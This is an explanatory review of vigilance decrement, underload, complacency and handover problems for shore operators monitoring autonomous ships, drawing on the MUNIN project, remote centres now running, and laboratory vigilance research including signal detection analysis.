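# Vigilance decrement and underload in the long, uneventful monitoring of autonomous ships

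## What does an operator ashore do while an autonomous ship sails without trouble?

An autonomous ship has an automated system that navigates for all or part of a voyage, with or without crew aboard. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recognises four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with some automated functions, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, a remotely controlled ship without seafarers aboard, and a ship whose operating system makes its own decisions. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, interprets every degree beyond the first as involving a remote operations centre, if only as a fallback. This is a control room ashore where people monitor ships and can control them. Older texts call it a shore control centre.

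Merchant ships spend much of their time on open sea, in calm weather and light traffic. An operator ashore watching a reliable ship in these conditions may have no need to act for many hours, but must still notice the rare problem that the ship's system misses. Porathe thinks that one person can safely monitor more than one ship at such times, and that keeping the operator alert will be the bigger problem. An article in HANSA (2021) also rates boredom as the greater risk once the technology is mature, with information overload following when an alarm finally sounds. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) identifies four influences on operators that recur in earlier work: boredom, information overload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next) and loss of skill.

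### Why a person stays in the role

Kooij (2024) writes in *Designing a Remote Control Center* that navigation systems have improved at collision avoidance and route following but are still far from able to replace a competent navigator. For this technical reason, most research assumes that someone ashore will monitor the ship. Part of the difficulty is that the collision regulations (COLREGs) require action "in ample time" and refer to the ordinary practice of seamen. Programmers have to turn such phrases into numbers, and Porathe (2023) points out in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that the right numbers change with the fairway, the weather and the traffic.

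A dangerous situation of this kind can arise while every component works. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) borrow this idea from the car industry, which recognises hazards caused by performance limits or gaps in the specification. The cruise ship Viking Sky, which had a full crew, came close to disaster in this way in a storm off Norway in March 2019. Automatic protection shut down its diesel generators because of low lubricating oil pressure, and the ship drifted to within a ship's length of grounding with 1,373 people aboard. The protection worked as intended, but the design did not allow for the ship's location. Porathe, who had only interim findings to work from, argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown, since sheltered water was about half an hour away.

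The other reason is that someone has to answer legally for the ship, and Porathe treats the remote operator as "the captain" for this purpose. The British government's *Competency Tables* for remote operators accordingly include, at management level, monitoring compliance with national and international rules. Who holds authority is still unsettled. In *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) studied Nordic ferries and shore centres with 44 maritime professionals. Some navigators wanted people aboard to keep control of manoeuvring for now, while a fleet engineer ashore wanted the centre to be the primary controller from the start.

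### The quiet watch that MUNIN planned

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, produced the most detailed plan for an uneventful watch. Its ship would sail without crew on the deep-sea leg, and a team aboard would handle departure and the approach to port. In *Final Report*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) describe a workstation with six displays: a dashboard for the selected ship, an electronic chart, a conning display (the ship's basic steering and motion data), a radar picture, a weather chart and an overview of all the ships in the operator's charge.

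The dashboard groups 145 items of information into nine panels, including voyage, sailing, observations, security, cargo and technical condition. Each panel has a flag. Green means all values are within preset limits, yellow means the operator needs to look at the panel and verify its information, and red means the operator needs to investigate immediately. On a quiet watch, every flag is green. Another indicator shows whether the ship is under autonomous, remote or onboard manual control, or has entered a fail-to-safe mode.

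Besides the flags, the operator would check slower changes. An early design in *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* (Porathe, 2014) includes trend lines that show stored measurements beside a forecast. It also has a status display that compares the remaining life of components with the hours left to the destination, and Porathe expected someone to update those assessments daily. Markers on a voyage timeline show routine paperwork, such as writing to the pilot about the next day's arrival and reporting to the vessel traffic centre.

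In the MUNIN plan, an operator who saw something wrong could upload a new voyage plan, change course or speed, take manual control, or call the supervisor, who would bring in an engineer or the centre's captain. MacKinnon and colleagues assumed that this captain, not the operator, would carry legal responsibility for the ships. The captain and operator would move to a separate situation room for close manoeuvring. Kongsberg's *Remote Operation Centre* (2022) gives the operator similar powers to intervene, including overriding the algorithm's decisions and sending commands directly to a ship's low-level control loops.

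One operator would look after up to six ships on open sea, and fewer as traffic increased. The limit is six because the operator would spend ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each ship, checking key parameters. Porathe later joked that he would now prefer five ships and ten minutes for coffee. For the other fifty minutes, the operator would see only the ship's flags on the overview, so a fault that raised no flag could go unnoticed until the next visit, even if the operator was perfectly attentive.

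Besides the operators, MUNIN's planners assumed one supervisor, one captain, one engineer and one relief operator for every 30 ships, in a centre that served about 100. Porathe describes the final design slightly differently, with three control rooms that each had six operators and a supervisor.

The project tested whether one person could manage six ships, but in busy scenarios. In simulator sessions in 2014 and 2015, participants dealt with another vessel that failed to give way, engine malfunctions and the transfer of control to a boarding team. A last round added simultaneous alarms on two ships and a distracting secondary task. MacKinnon and colleagues kept the hypothesis that one operator could monitor six ships, though they called the result for two simultaneous events inconclusive because they had analysed only part of the data. None of the scenarios they describe was a long watch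 in which nothing happened. They acknowledged that if all went to plan, the operator would do nothing but monitor all day, and that too little mental work could also degrade performance. The tests therefore give some support for six ships as a limit on overload, but they do not show that one operator can safely monitor six ships on a quiet day.

### Centres running in 2025 and 2026

Present practice involves much more social contact than the MUNIN plan. In Norway, Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen launched the Massterly Chief-to-Shore project in November 2024. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the project gained approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore and in October to operate two per operator. In February 2026 it began a three-vessel trial with the container vessel Yara Birkeland and two ASKO vessels,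 Marit and Therese. The technician ashore had alarms, camera feeds and drawings of the ships on his screens, and he spoke with bridge crews who were still aboard. He said the job would be "quite lonely" without that dialogue.

It is mainly engineers who have moved ashore. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that three ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard, and one chief engineer in a remote operations centre oversees all three. The partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. Marit, designed to cross the Oslofjord without crew, still carries two people while awaiting final approval. The IMO's new code for autonomous ships is voluntary for now, so national authorities have a large say in when crews can leave the ships.

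Operators at other centres supervise uncrewed vessels more actively than MUNIN foresaw. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Carsten Haagensen (2026), an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, describes its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East. One shore centre supervises several uncrewed vessels at once, and he says operators still actively manage the work. He is describing his own company's business and gives no figures for workload or for hours without an intervention.

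Man and Persson visited one centre with up to 13 screens at a single workstation. At another, when an operator was dealing with a serious event on one ship, a backup operator temporarily took over monitoring the fleet. Participants thought this arrangement might be fragile with more ships. Another organisation envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ships, which is two to three ships per navigator, compared with six in MUNIN. The ferry crossings in the study often last only 10 to 30 minutes, so the quiet spells are short but recur all day. Participants frequently named declining vigilance and mind wandering as risks. These are informed expectations, because the researchers interviewed and observed people but did not measure detection.

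None of these accounts describes one person monitoring six uncrewed merchant ships across an ocean, so evidence about that task has to come from simulators and other kinds of work.

### The basic terms, on one invented voyage

Suppose a bulk carrier with no crew is crossing the South Atlantic. It is one of six ships that an operator ashore is monitoring. She comes on duty at eight in the morning after a full night's sleep. Nothing happens until noon, when a wooden fishing boat without a transponder appears as a faint, intermittent radar echo. The ship's system classes the echo as wave clutter, and the status flags stay green.

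A *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection, or slowing of response, as a person keeps watching for rare signals. An echo that the operator would have picked out quickly at half past eight is one she sees late or not at all on the same screen at noon. The relevant measure is *time on task*, which is how long she has been watching without a break, rather than how long she has been on shift. If she had come back from a break at a quarter to twelve, then at noon she would be four hours into the shift but only fifteen minutes into the task.

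Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such judgements, allows two explanations for the miss. Her *sensitivity* (d′) may have fallen, so that she is worse at telling a boat from clutter than before. Or her *response criterion* (c) may have risen, so that she now needs more evidence before she reports something she has noticed.

*Underload* is a level of task demand so low that performance or readiness suffers. It depends on the work rather than on how long someone has been doing it. Monitoring six ships with green flags demands very little of the operator even at five past eight, before any decrement could have set in.

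*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its actual risk of failure warrants. Suppose a ship has classified every contact correctly for weeks, so on her rounds the operator reads its flags and skips the radar picture. If the ship then fails to flag a boat, she misses it, though she would have recognised it had she looked at the radar. The definition refers to actual risk because skipping a check on equipment that almost never fails may be a sensible use of time.

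A supervisor is *out of the loop* when she no longer knows what the system is doing well enough to step in promptly. Suppose a red flag appears at one o'clock and the operator sees it at once, but the ship has altered course twice since she last checked on it. She does not know which vessels it was avoiding or what it will do next, and she needs several minutes to find out. Porathe lists lapses of vigilance, complacency, a passive role and poor feedback from the displays as causes.

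*Sleepiness* is the pressure to fall asleep, which grows with hours awake and peaks at night. Our operator slept well and it is midday, but all of these problems can still affect her. A tired colleague on a busy harbour approach could be fully informed about the ship and still struggle to stay awake.

### Handover and takeover

In a *handover*, the automated system detects a problem and passes control to the operator. In one MUNIN test scenario, another vessel fails to give way as the collision regulations require, a red flag appears, and the operator assesses the situation with the supervisor and steers the ship remotely if necessary. The main difficulty is how long the operator takes to get ready. Porathe thinks that a watch officer who has followed a situation from the bridge may be ready within seconds, while an operator who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes.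 His proposed alert display offers some protection against a slow response. It counts down to the ship's own manoeuvre, which the ship carries out even if the operator never responds or the communication link fails.

In a *takeover*, the operator detects a problem unprompted and takes control, as our operator would if she spotted the fishing boat behind the green flags and turned the ship away. The countdown would not help her because, as Porathe notes, the alert display never opens when the system has not detected the situation. Something similar already happens on crewed ferries. Man and Persson heard of automated systems switching modes without an alarm during critical approaches, so crews could only react to the consequences.

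Whether operators can take over without being asked depends on how the centre defines their job. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes a backup operator, who evaluates incoming information and judges whether to step in, from a passive one, who stands by until the system requests help. Centres that alert people only to exceptions rely on passive operators, so they provide only for handovers, which the system initiates.

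A vigilance decrement is most harmful in a takeover, because a takeover depends on the operator's own attention from the start. The operator also has less information than a crew would. Engineers told Man and Persson that aboard ship they often notice a developing fault by an odd sound or smell, before any value crosses an alarm threshold. Ashore, the operator has to find the same fault on a screen, in the ten minutes she spends on that ship.

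## How does the detection of rare events change during a long watch?

Research on this question began with British aircrews who patrolled the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, watching their radar screens for German submarines. Like the operator ashore, they had to notice a faint echo that might come at any time or not at all. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council, the observers were well trained and had strong reasons to do well, but they missed more echoes as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating the cause in 1943.

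### Mackworth's Clock Test

Mackworth examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced the main features in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a thin pointer, like a clock hand, that moved round a plain white background in imitation of a radar sweep. It advanced one step about every second. At irregular intervals it took a double step, and the observer had to press a button. There were twelve double steps in each half hour of the two-hour session, so about one step in 150 was a signal.

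In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, observers' accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then fell more slowly until the end of the watch. Mackworth later found a similar decline with sounds. A telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, and so did telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, according to the history of the field in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025).

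The size of the decline varies between experiments. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that each presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from around 85% to around 75%. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to just over 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

The timing of the decline in detection is fairly regular. Teichner's 1974 review of many different tasks, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises, found that the decline ended after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within a few minutes. If a shore operator follows the same curve, her detection declines mostly early in the first hour and then stays at the lower level.

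Observers also become slower. In 1958 McCormack found that response times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. In the same year, Jenkins had people watch a clock display for double steps while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Their responses to the light slowed as their detection of the double steps got worse. On average, they detected the most double steps and made the fewest false reports when they responded fastest to the light. Klein and Feltmate infer that fast responses and good detection both reflect an alert state. On a ship watch, an operator who notices a fishing boat five minutes late may have lost the time she needed to avoid it.

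### Telling caution from poor discrimination

Signal detection theory separates a loss of sensitivity from a stricter response criterion. It assumes that each look at the radar provides evidence whose strength varies by chance. Wave clutter usually gives weaker evidence of a boat than a real boat does, but the two ranges overlap. The observer reports a boat whenever the evidence exceeds her response criterion. Her report is a hit if a boat is there and a false alarm if there is only clutter.

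To calculate the two measures, an analyst converts the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) into z-scores. A z-score expresses a proportion as a distance from the mean of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centre of the clutter range and the centre of the boat range. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those centres. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive criterion means the observer tends to say nothing when in doubt.

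Suppose an observer starts a watch by detecting 90% of boats and giving a false alarm on 5% of occasions with only clutter. The z-scores are 1.282 and −1.645, so d′ is about 2.93 and c about 0.18. Later in the watch she detects only 80% of boats. The table gives three hypothetical ways this could happen.

| Point in the watch | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
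| Later, more cautious | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Later, worse at discriminating | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, not looking one-ninth of the time | 80% | 4.4% | 2.54 | 0.43 |

In every later case, the operator misses twice as many boats as at the start, so we can't tell from the hit rate alone what has changed. If her false alarm rate falls to 2%, d′ (sensitivity) barely changes while c (the response criterion) rises sharply, so nearly all of the change comes from her being more reluctant to report a boat.

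If her false alarms stay at 5%, d′ falls to about 2.49, because boats and clutter now look more alike to her. The value of c also rises, even though she demands no more evidence than before, because the midpoint between the two ranges has moved closer to the clutter while her cut-off has stayed where it was.

In the last row, the observer lapses for one-ninth of the time. She is looking away or thinking about something else, so she reports nothing, whether or not a boat is there. Her hits and false alarms both fall by a ninth. Simple signal detection theory does not account for lapses, so its formulas give lower sensitivity and greater caution, although neither has changed while she is paying attention.

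### Task features that steepen the decline

The event rate is the number of things an observer has to judge per minute, whether or not they are signals. In the Clock Test every step is an event, so the rate is about 60. At high event rates, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their performance declines more steeply. Experimenters still found this effect when they held constant the share of events that were signals, so the rarity of signals can explain at most part of it. Irregular timing also makes performance worse, because observers can no longer rest between events. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several investigators who consider event rate probably the most powerful feature of all.

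Memory load matters most when the event rate is also high. Researchers call a task successive if people must compare each event with a standard they hold in memory, and simultaneous if the display shows everything needed for the judgement. Deciding whether an echo is stronger than it was when the operator last checked the ship is a successive task, while picking out a boat from clutter is a simultaneous one.

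In Parasuraman (1979), listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, which is a simultaneous task. Others had to notice when a repeated tone was slightly louder than usual, which depends on remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, so listeners probably became more cautious. Sensitivity fell only among those who had to remember the loudness at the faster rate. Earlier studies that Parasuraman reviewed showed the same pattern, although combining a memory demand with a fast rate did not reduce sensitivity every time.

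See and colleagues (1995) found some loss of sensitivity in most of the conditions they analysed, including many outside Parasuraman's combination. Their meta-analysis covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average loss on this scale was 0.73 and the median was 0.55.

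See and colleagues also separated sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from symbolic ones, such as a particular digit. Klein and Feltmate explain that the effect of event rate depended on this distinction. The predicted loss of sensitivity rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest for successive tasks with sensory signals, and to about 0.5 for simultaneous tasks with symbolic signals. In the other two combinations, a faster rate slightly reduced the loss. Sensitivity can therefore still fall when the display is slow.

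Salience, or how much a signal stands out, has a more predictable effect. People detect stronger signals more often, and their performance is more stable over time. Longer signals are also easier to detect, with diminishing gains up to about four seconds. When Corcoran and colleagues (1977) abruptly made the sounds in a listening task louder halfway through, people detected more signals for the rest of the session. Observers do worse when a signal could appear in several places, and they favour the places where signals are most likely. On a shore display, this habit would make operators more likely to miss a boat approaching from a usually empty part of the sea.

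Rarity lowers detection partly by changing what people expect. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), a row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and observers looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. These signals made up between 2% and 36% of rows. People had more hits and more false alarms when signals were common. As time passed, they became more cautious about reporting signals, especially when signals were rare, but their d′, a measure of how well they could tell signals from non-signals, did not change.

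Craig (1978) suggested that observers begin by expecting too many signals and gradually adjust their reports to the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. It implies that becoming more cautious about reporting can be a reasonable response to experience. An operator who has reported ten suspicious echoes and found that all were clutter has good reason to hesitate over the eleventh, even though it may be a boat.

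Detection also depends on earlier training. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later outperformed those who had trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became automatic, and their performance on the automatic task then stayed steady throughout the watch. This kind of practice suits a signal that always looks the same, such as a particular warning symbol, better than an unforeseen hazard.

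### The dispute over what declines

Researchers who first applied signal detection theory to watches disagreed about whether observers became more cautious or less sensitive. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more cautious, although their experiment did not show the usual fall in hits. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell when people watched a continuously moving clock hand for occasional pauses. Event rate explained some of the conflict. In a later study, Jane Mackworth asked people to detect occasional brighter flashes, and d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

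By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed about 30 further studies that applied it to vigilance. The studies consistently found that observers became more cautious about reporting a signal as the watch went on. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues shifted opinion towards the view that loss of sensitivity is more widespread.

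Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) challenged that view. They argued that many modern tasks are so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. An observer who becomes more cautious should have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but false alarms cannot fall below zero, so the analyst sees only the fall in hits and mistakes it for a loss of sensitivity.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that growing caution reduces an observer's hits from 90% to 80% and her false alarms from 0.5% to 0.13% between the first and second periods of a watch, while her d′ stays at 3.86. If each period contains only 100 non-signals, she may well give no false alarms in either. Zero has no usable z-score, so the analyst replaces it with the same small figure in both periods, say 0.5%. Her d′ then appears to fall from 3.86 to 3.42. With 10,000 non-signals in each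 period, the record would show about 50 false alarms and then about 13, and the analyst could see that she had become more cautious.

To test the argument, Thomson and his co-authors showed people words and asked them to respond to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the second group, the other words also included lures, which named animals without four legs and appeared as often as targets. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, both groups appeared to become less sensitive and more cautious. When they compared only targets and lures, the increase in caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

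Other data support part of this criticism. In a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021), sensitivity declined only among participants whose false alarms were already close to zero. McCarley and colleagues (2021) showed by simulation that A′, a popular alternative to d′, falls whenever an observer becomes either more or less cautious than neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant.

Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that Thomson and colleagues' argument had theoretical and methodological faults. Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignored large parts of the literature, and note that the paper's title limits the claim to "modern" tasks. The argument is hard to use against Parasuraman's experiment, because his listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which gave his estimates of sensitivity far more information than a few false alarms would have.

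Lapses complicate both positions. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that observers may stop attending to the display, but most later work considered only sensitivity and caution. McCarley and Yamani (2021) estimated all three by plotting how often people reported a signal against its strength. If observers become more cautious, the curve moves towards stronger signals. If they become less sensitive, it flattens. If they lapse, they sometimes miss even very strong signals, so the curve levels off below 100%. McCarley and Yamani found good evidence of all three changes between early and late performance.

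The sensitivity result has not proved robust. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to the data from Luna and colleagues, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that later studies using this method support only greater caution and lapses as reliable contributors to the vigilance decrement.

The best-supported explanation for the drop in detections during a watch is that people become more cautious about reporting events, though support for lapses of attention has grown since 2021. Sensitivity, the ability to tell events from background, probably also falls in some tasks, particularly fast ones with a memory load, but the average loss that See and colleagues reported may be too large. Klein and Feltmate want researchers to repeat See and colleagues' kind of task classification with methods that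 don't produce false declines in sensitivity.

The distinction matters for how a centre ashore handles false alarms. A cautious operator has seen the faint echo behind the green flags and decided that it is not worth reporting, so criticising false alarms could make her even more reluctant to report. A more tolerant policy would not help an operator who has lapsed, because she has not taken in the echo at all.

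### How far a ship watch resembles the laboratory

In 2013, Peter Hancock questioned whether the laboratory task itself creates the decrement. If it does, the task would be a poor guide to real watches. Jerison had worried about a similar problem decades earlier. The psychologist Donald Norman advised him to change his experiments so that people would give more false alarms, which would make d′ easier to calculate. Jerison objected that most observers in vigilance experiments naturally give few or no false alarms, and that increasing the number might stop the task from testing sustained attention.

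The problem appeared on patrol over the Bay of Biscay before Mackworth built his clock, which is one answer to Hancock. More realistic simulations have also produced a decline. Johnson and McMenemy (1989) had soldiers stand in a simulated foxhole for three hours and fire at silhouettes of enemy troops that popped up. The soldiers detected the targets more slowly as time went on.

In the late 1970s the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tested something closer to a shore operator's display. Twenty-six men and 26 women each spent two hours watching a simulation of a future, highly automated air traffic radar. The screen always showed sixteen targets, and ten times in each half hour the letters and numbers on it changed in a specified way. People took significantly longer to detect these changes as the session went on. The changes were far more frequent than serious failures on a reliable ship,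 but participants had many objects to watch and no responses to make between changes.

Evidence from professional controllers is less direct. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded brain activity in students during a simple reaction test and in ten air traffic controllers during simulated traffic, including a 45-minute scenario of mostly automated traffic. Similar patterns accompanied low vigilance in both settings, and the researchers used them to classify the controllers' state with up to 84% accuracy. This suggests that the laboratory and the control room can produce a similar mental state, but it does not show how many problems a controller in that state would miss.

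Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, tested 38 controllers before and after real shifts. Physical signs of arousal declined, but as a group the controllers did no worse on a reaction-time test. This is only weak evidence that they remained vigilant. The combined physical measure fell short of statistical significance. Controllers also have to stop work to take the reaction test, and Mackworth's telephone call showed that an interruption can restore attention, so a test after the shift may miss a decline during it.

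Some experiments with complex displays found little or no decline in detection. Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Detection hardly fell even over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Jerison used three displays and found the opposite, a decline that began with the first signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats this conflict as unresolved. A shore operator monitoring six ships could therefore show a steep decline, or perform steadily but inadequately throughout the watch.

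The fishing boat on the invented voyage is in many ways like the signals used in laboratory vigilance experiments. It is rare, faint and similar to the clutter around it, and nothing tells the operator when or where to look. She watches mainly by eye and gets no feedback about a miss unless someone discovers it. These features all make a decline in detection more likely, particularly in takeovers, where no alarm prompts her.

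Other features of the watch should help her. Her displays change slowly on open sea, so she has far fewer events to judge than the 60 a minute of the Clock Test. Many of her signals also last longer than the test's momentary double step. A red flag, for example, can stay on the screen until she sees it. Broadbent concluded in 1971, from the research up to then, that detections do not decline when signals persist. A long watch will probably only delay her response to a lasting signal, as in the air traffic simulation. She is more likely to miss an intermittent radar echo, because it may have faded by the time she looks.

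A quiet period may also make operators miss more once traffic builds up. Krulewitz and colleagues (1975) found that people switched from a low event rate to a high one partway through a watch then detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the high rate from the start. The same might happen to an operator whose ship sails from empty ocean into a fishing fleet.

Her work is also more varied than watching one pointer, since her rounds under the MUNIN plan would include checking weather, machinery and paperwork. Most laboratory experiments use a single task, as Rann and Almor (2025) point out in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. They had 123 people detect targets for about 12 minutes while performing a tracking task based on driving. Performance began to decline at different times on different measures, especially when targets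 came quickly. A single curve from the Clock Test therefore cannot represent everything a shore operator does.

The greatest difference between the laboratory and a shore centre is how often signals occur. Mackworth's observers had 24 an hour, while a shore operator might go months without seeing a hazard that her ship has missed. Laboratory results on rarity suggest that this would make her more cautious, but they come from signals that were far more common. Her watch would have too few real events for a centre to measure her hit rate. The centre could test her by planting artificial hazards on her display, but she would then expect hazards more often, which could improve the performance it was measuring.

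## Why does attention drift when there is little to do?

Theories of the vigilance decrement, which began to appear about twenty years after Mackworth's experiments, disagree about whether a quiet watch is too demanding or not demanding enough. Overload theories hold that continuous monitoring uses up a mental resource the operator needs in order to concentrate. Underload theories hold that the operator has too little to think about, so her attention goes elsewhere. The difference matters in practice because extra work should relieve underload but make overload worse. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, note that researchers have not yet reached a consensus on the cause.

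### Few actions, much effort

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that monitoring is demanding. They cited evidence that vigilance tasks leave people less engaged and more distressed, and that harder tasks have a larger effect. This seems at odds with describing the same work as underload.

Underload and effort refer to different things. Underload describes what the task requires, which on a quiet watch is a few decisions and almost no actions. Effort is the work of keeping attention on a screen that does nothing to hold it. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* likewise argues that vigilance tasks in general are seldom complex, and that the difficulty lies in staying attentive to something monotonous. Traffic holds the operator's attention on a busy harbour approach, but in the empty South Atlantic she has to keep bringing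 it back herself.

Researchers measure demand and effort separately. They can measure demand by counting events per minute or actions per hour. They usually measure effort with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the mental demand, effort and frustration of a task they have just finished. An operator who takes only two actions during a watch could still rate it as hard work.

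The laboratory ratings come from people who were trying to do well, usually for an hour or two, on displays that changed every few seconds. An operator who has seen only green flags for three months may stop trying. Her watch would then feel easy, so a centre should not take a low rating of effort as a sign that she is monitoring well.

### Boredom, mind wandering, passive fatigue and sleepiness

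An operator can be in one of these four states without being in the others, although people often use the words for them interchangeably.

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting a satisfying activity, being unable to engage in one, and blaming the surroundings for it. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, asking either how bored people feel now or how easily they get bored in general. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe surveys in which people who were easily bored also reported more everyday lapses of attention. This is a correlation, so something other than boredom could cause the lapses.

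Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task, whether deliberately or unintentionally. It may help people cope with boredom, so an operator planning her holiday may be less bored than a colleague forcing himself to watch the radar. Researchers measure it by interrupting people to ask what they were just thinking about, although each interruption also breaks the monotony they want to study. Estimates of how much time people spend mind wandering range from 24% to 60%. Casner and Schooler questioned pilots in this way as they flew an approach in a simulator. The pilots' minds wandered more when automation was high and they had no tasks to perform with the system. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated matters rather than planning ahead.

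Smallwood and colleagues suggest that mind wandering can reinforce itself. A person who takes in less of what is happening understands the situation less well, so the display makes less sense to her and holds less of her attention, and her mind wanders further. If this is right, an operator could gradually lose track of the situation without any single serious lapse.

Passive fatigue is a loss of alertness caused by monotony and lack of stimulation. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes it from active fatigue, which comes from sustained mental load. The usual signs of passive fatigue are shrinking pupils and slower reactions. Körber and colleagues had people monitor a simulated car that controlled its own speed and steering. The participants' pupils narrowed steadily, they tended to respond more slowly to occasional odd sounds,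 and they reported more mind wandering by the end.

Researchers can measure sleepiness by asking people to rate it, for example on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or by recording eyelid closure or slow brain waves. They also commonly use the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, in which a counter starts at unpredictable moments and the person stops it as fast as possible. Passive fatigue slows reactions too, so a poor score can reflect either sleepiness or passive fatigue. The difference matters because a sleepy operator needs sleep, while more interesting work may revive one who is passively fatigued.

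### Falling arousal

The oldest explanation based on underload is that a monotonous watch lowers arousal, the body's general readiness to react. Chong and Baldwin trace this to the locus coeruleus, a structure in the brainstem that supplies almost all the norepinephrine in the outer layer of the brain. Its cells fire at a steady background rate and in short bursts when something relevant appears. At a moderate background rate the bursts stand out, so a relevant signal gets priority. At very low or very high rates the brain responds less selectively, and the operator is more easily distracted.

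Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine reduced the decrement, which suggests that arousal is involved. More recently, Unsworth and Robison used pupil size to estimate the activity of the locus coeruleus. Smaller pupils before a signal and a weaker pupil response to it were associated with worse performance and more thoughts unrelated to the task.

*Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) offers weaker support. In the study, 24 students spent an hour naming the colours in which words appeared, some of them with a constant tone playing throughout. Communication between brain regions declined over the hour without the tone and stayed high with it. However, the task was very different from a quiet watch, because the students had to answer every item within a time limit and a fake indicator showed them doing worse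 than their peers.

Arousal explains some failures better than others. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish responding quickly to an obvious signal from deciding whether a rare signal is present. Caffeine and exercise affect these two abilities differently. On a ship watch, low arousal may therefore explain a slow response to a red flag better than it explains mistaking a fishing boat for clutter.

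Physiological evidence also poses a problem for arousal theory, because heart rate and skin conductance, two standard signs of arousal, do not reliably track vigilance (Davies and Parasuraman, 1982). The modern version of the theory avoids this problem by using brain activity instead, but it allows either too little or too much background firing to explain poor performance. Chong and Baldwin link the search for something more rewarding to high firing, while the small pupils in Unsworth and Robison's experiments point to low firing. Both may occur, but the theory is hard to test unless researchers predict which to expect.

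### Depleted resources

Warm and his co-authors favour an overload explanation. They argue that telling signals from background draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which a continuous watch leaves no time to replenish. Performance should therefore fall faster on harder tasks, as several studies reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues found. Sleep deprivation also steepens the decline, especially when demands are high. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which accuracy declined more when people had to remember locations, or locations and words together. However, Hemmerich and colleagues note that other studies found no effect of memory load.

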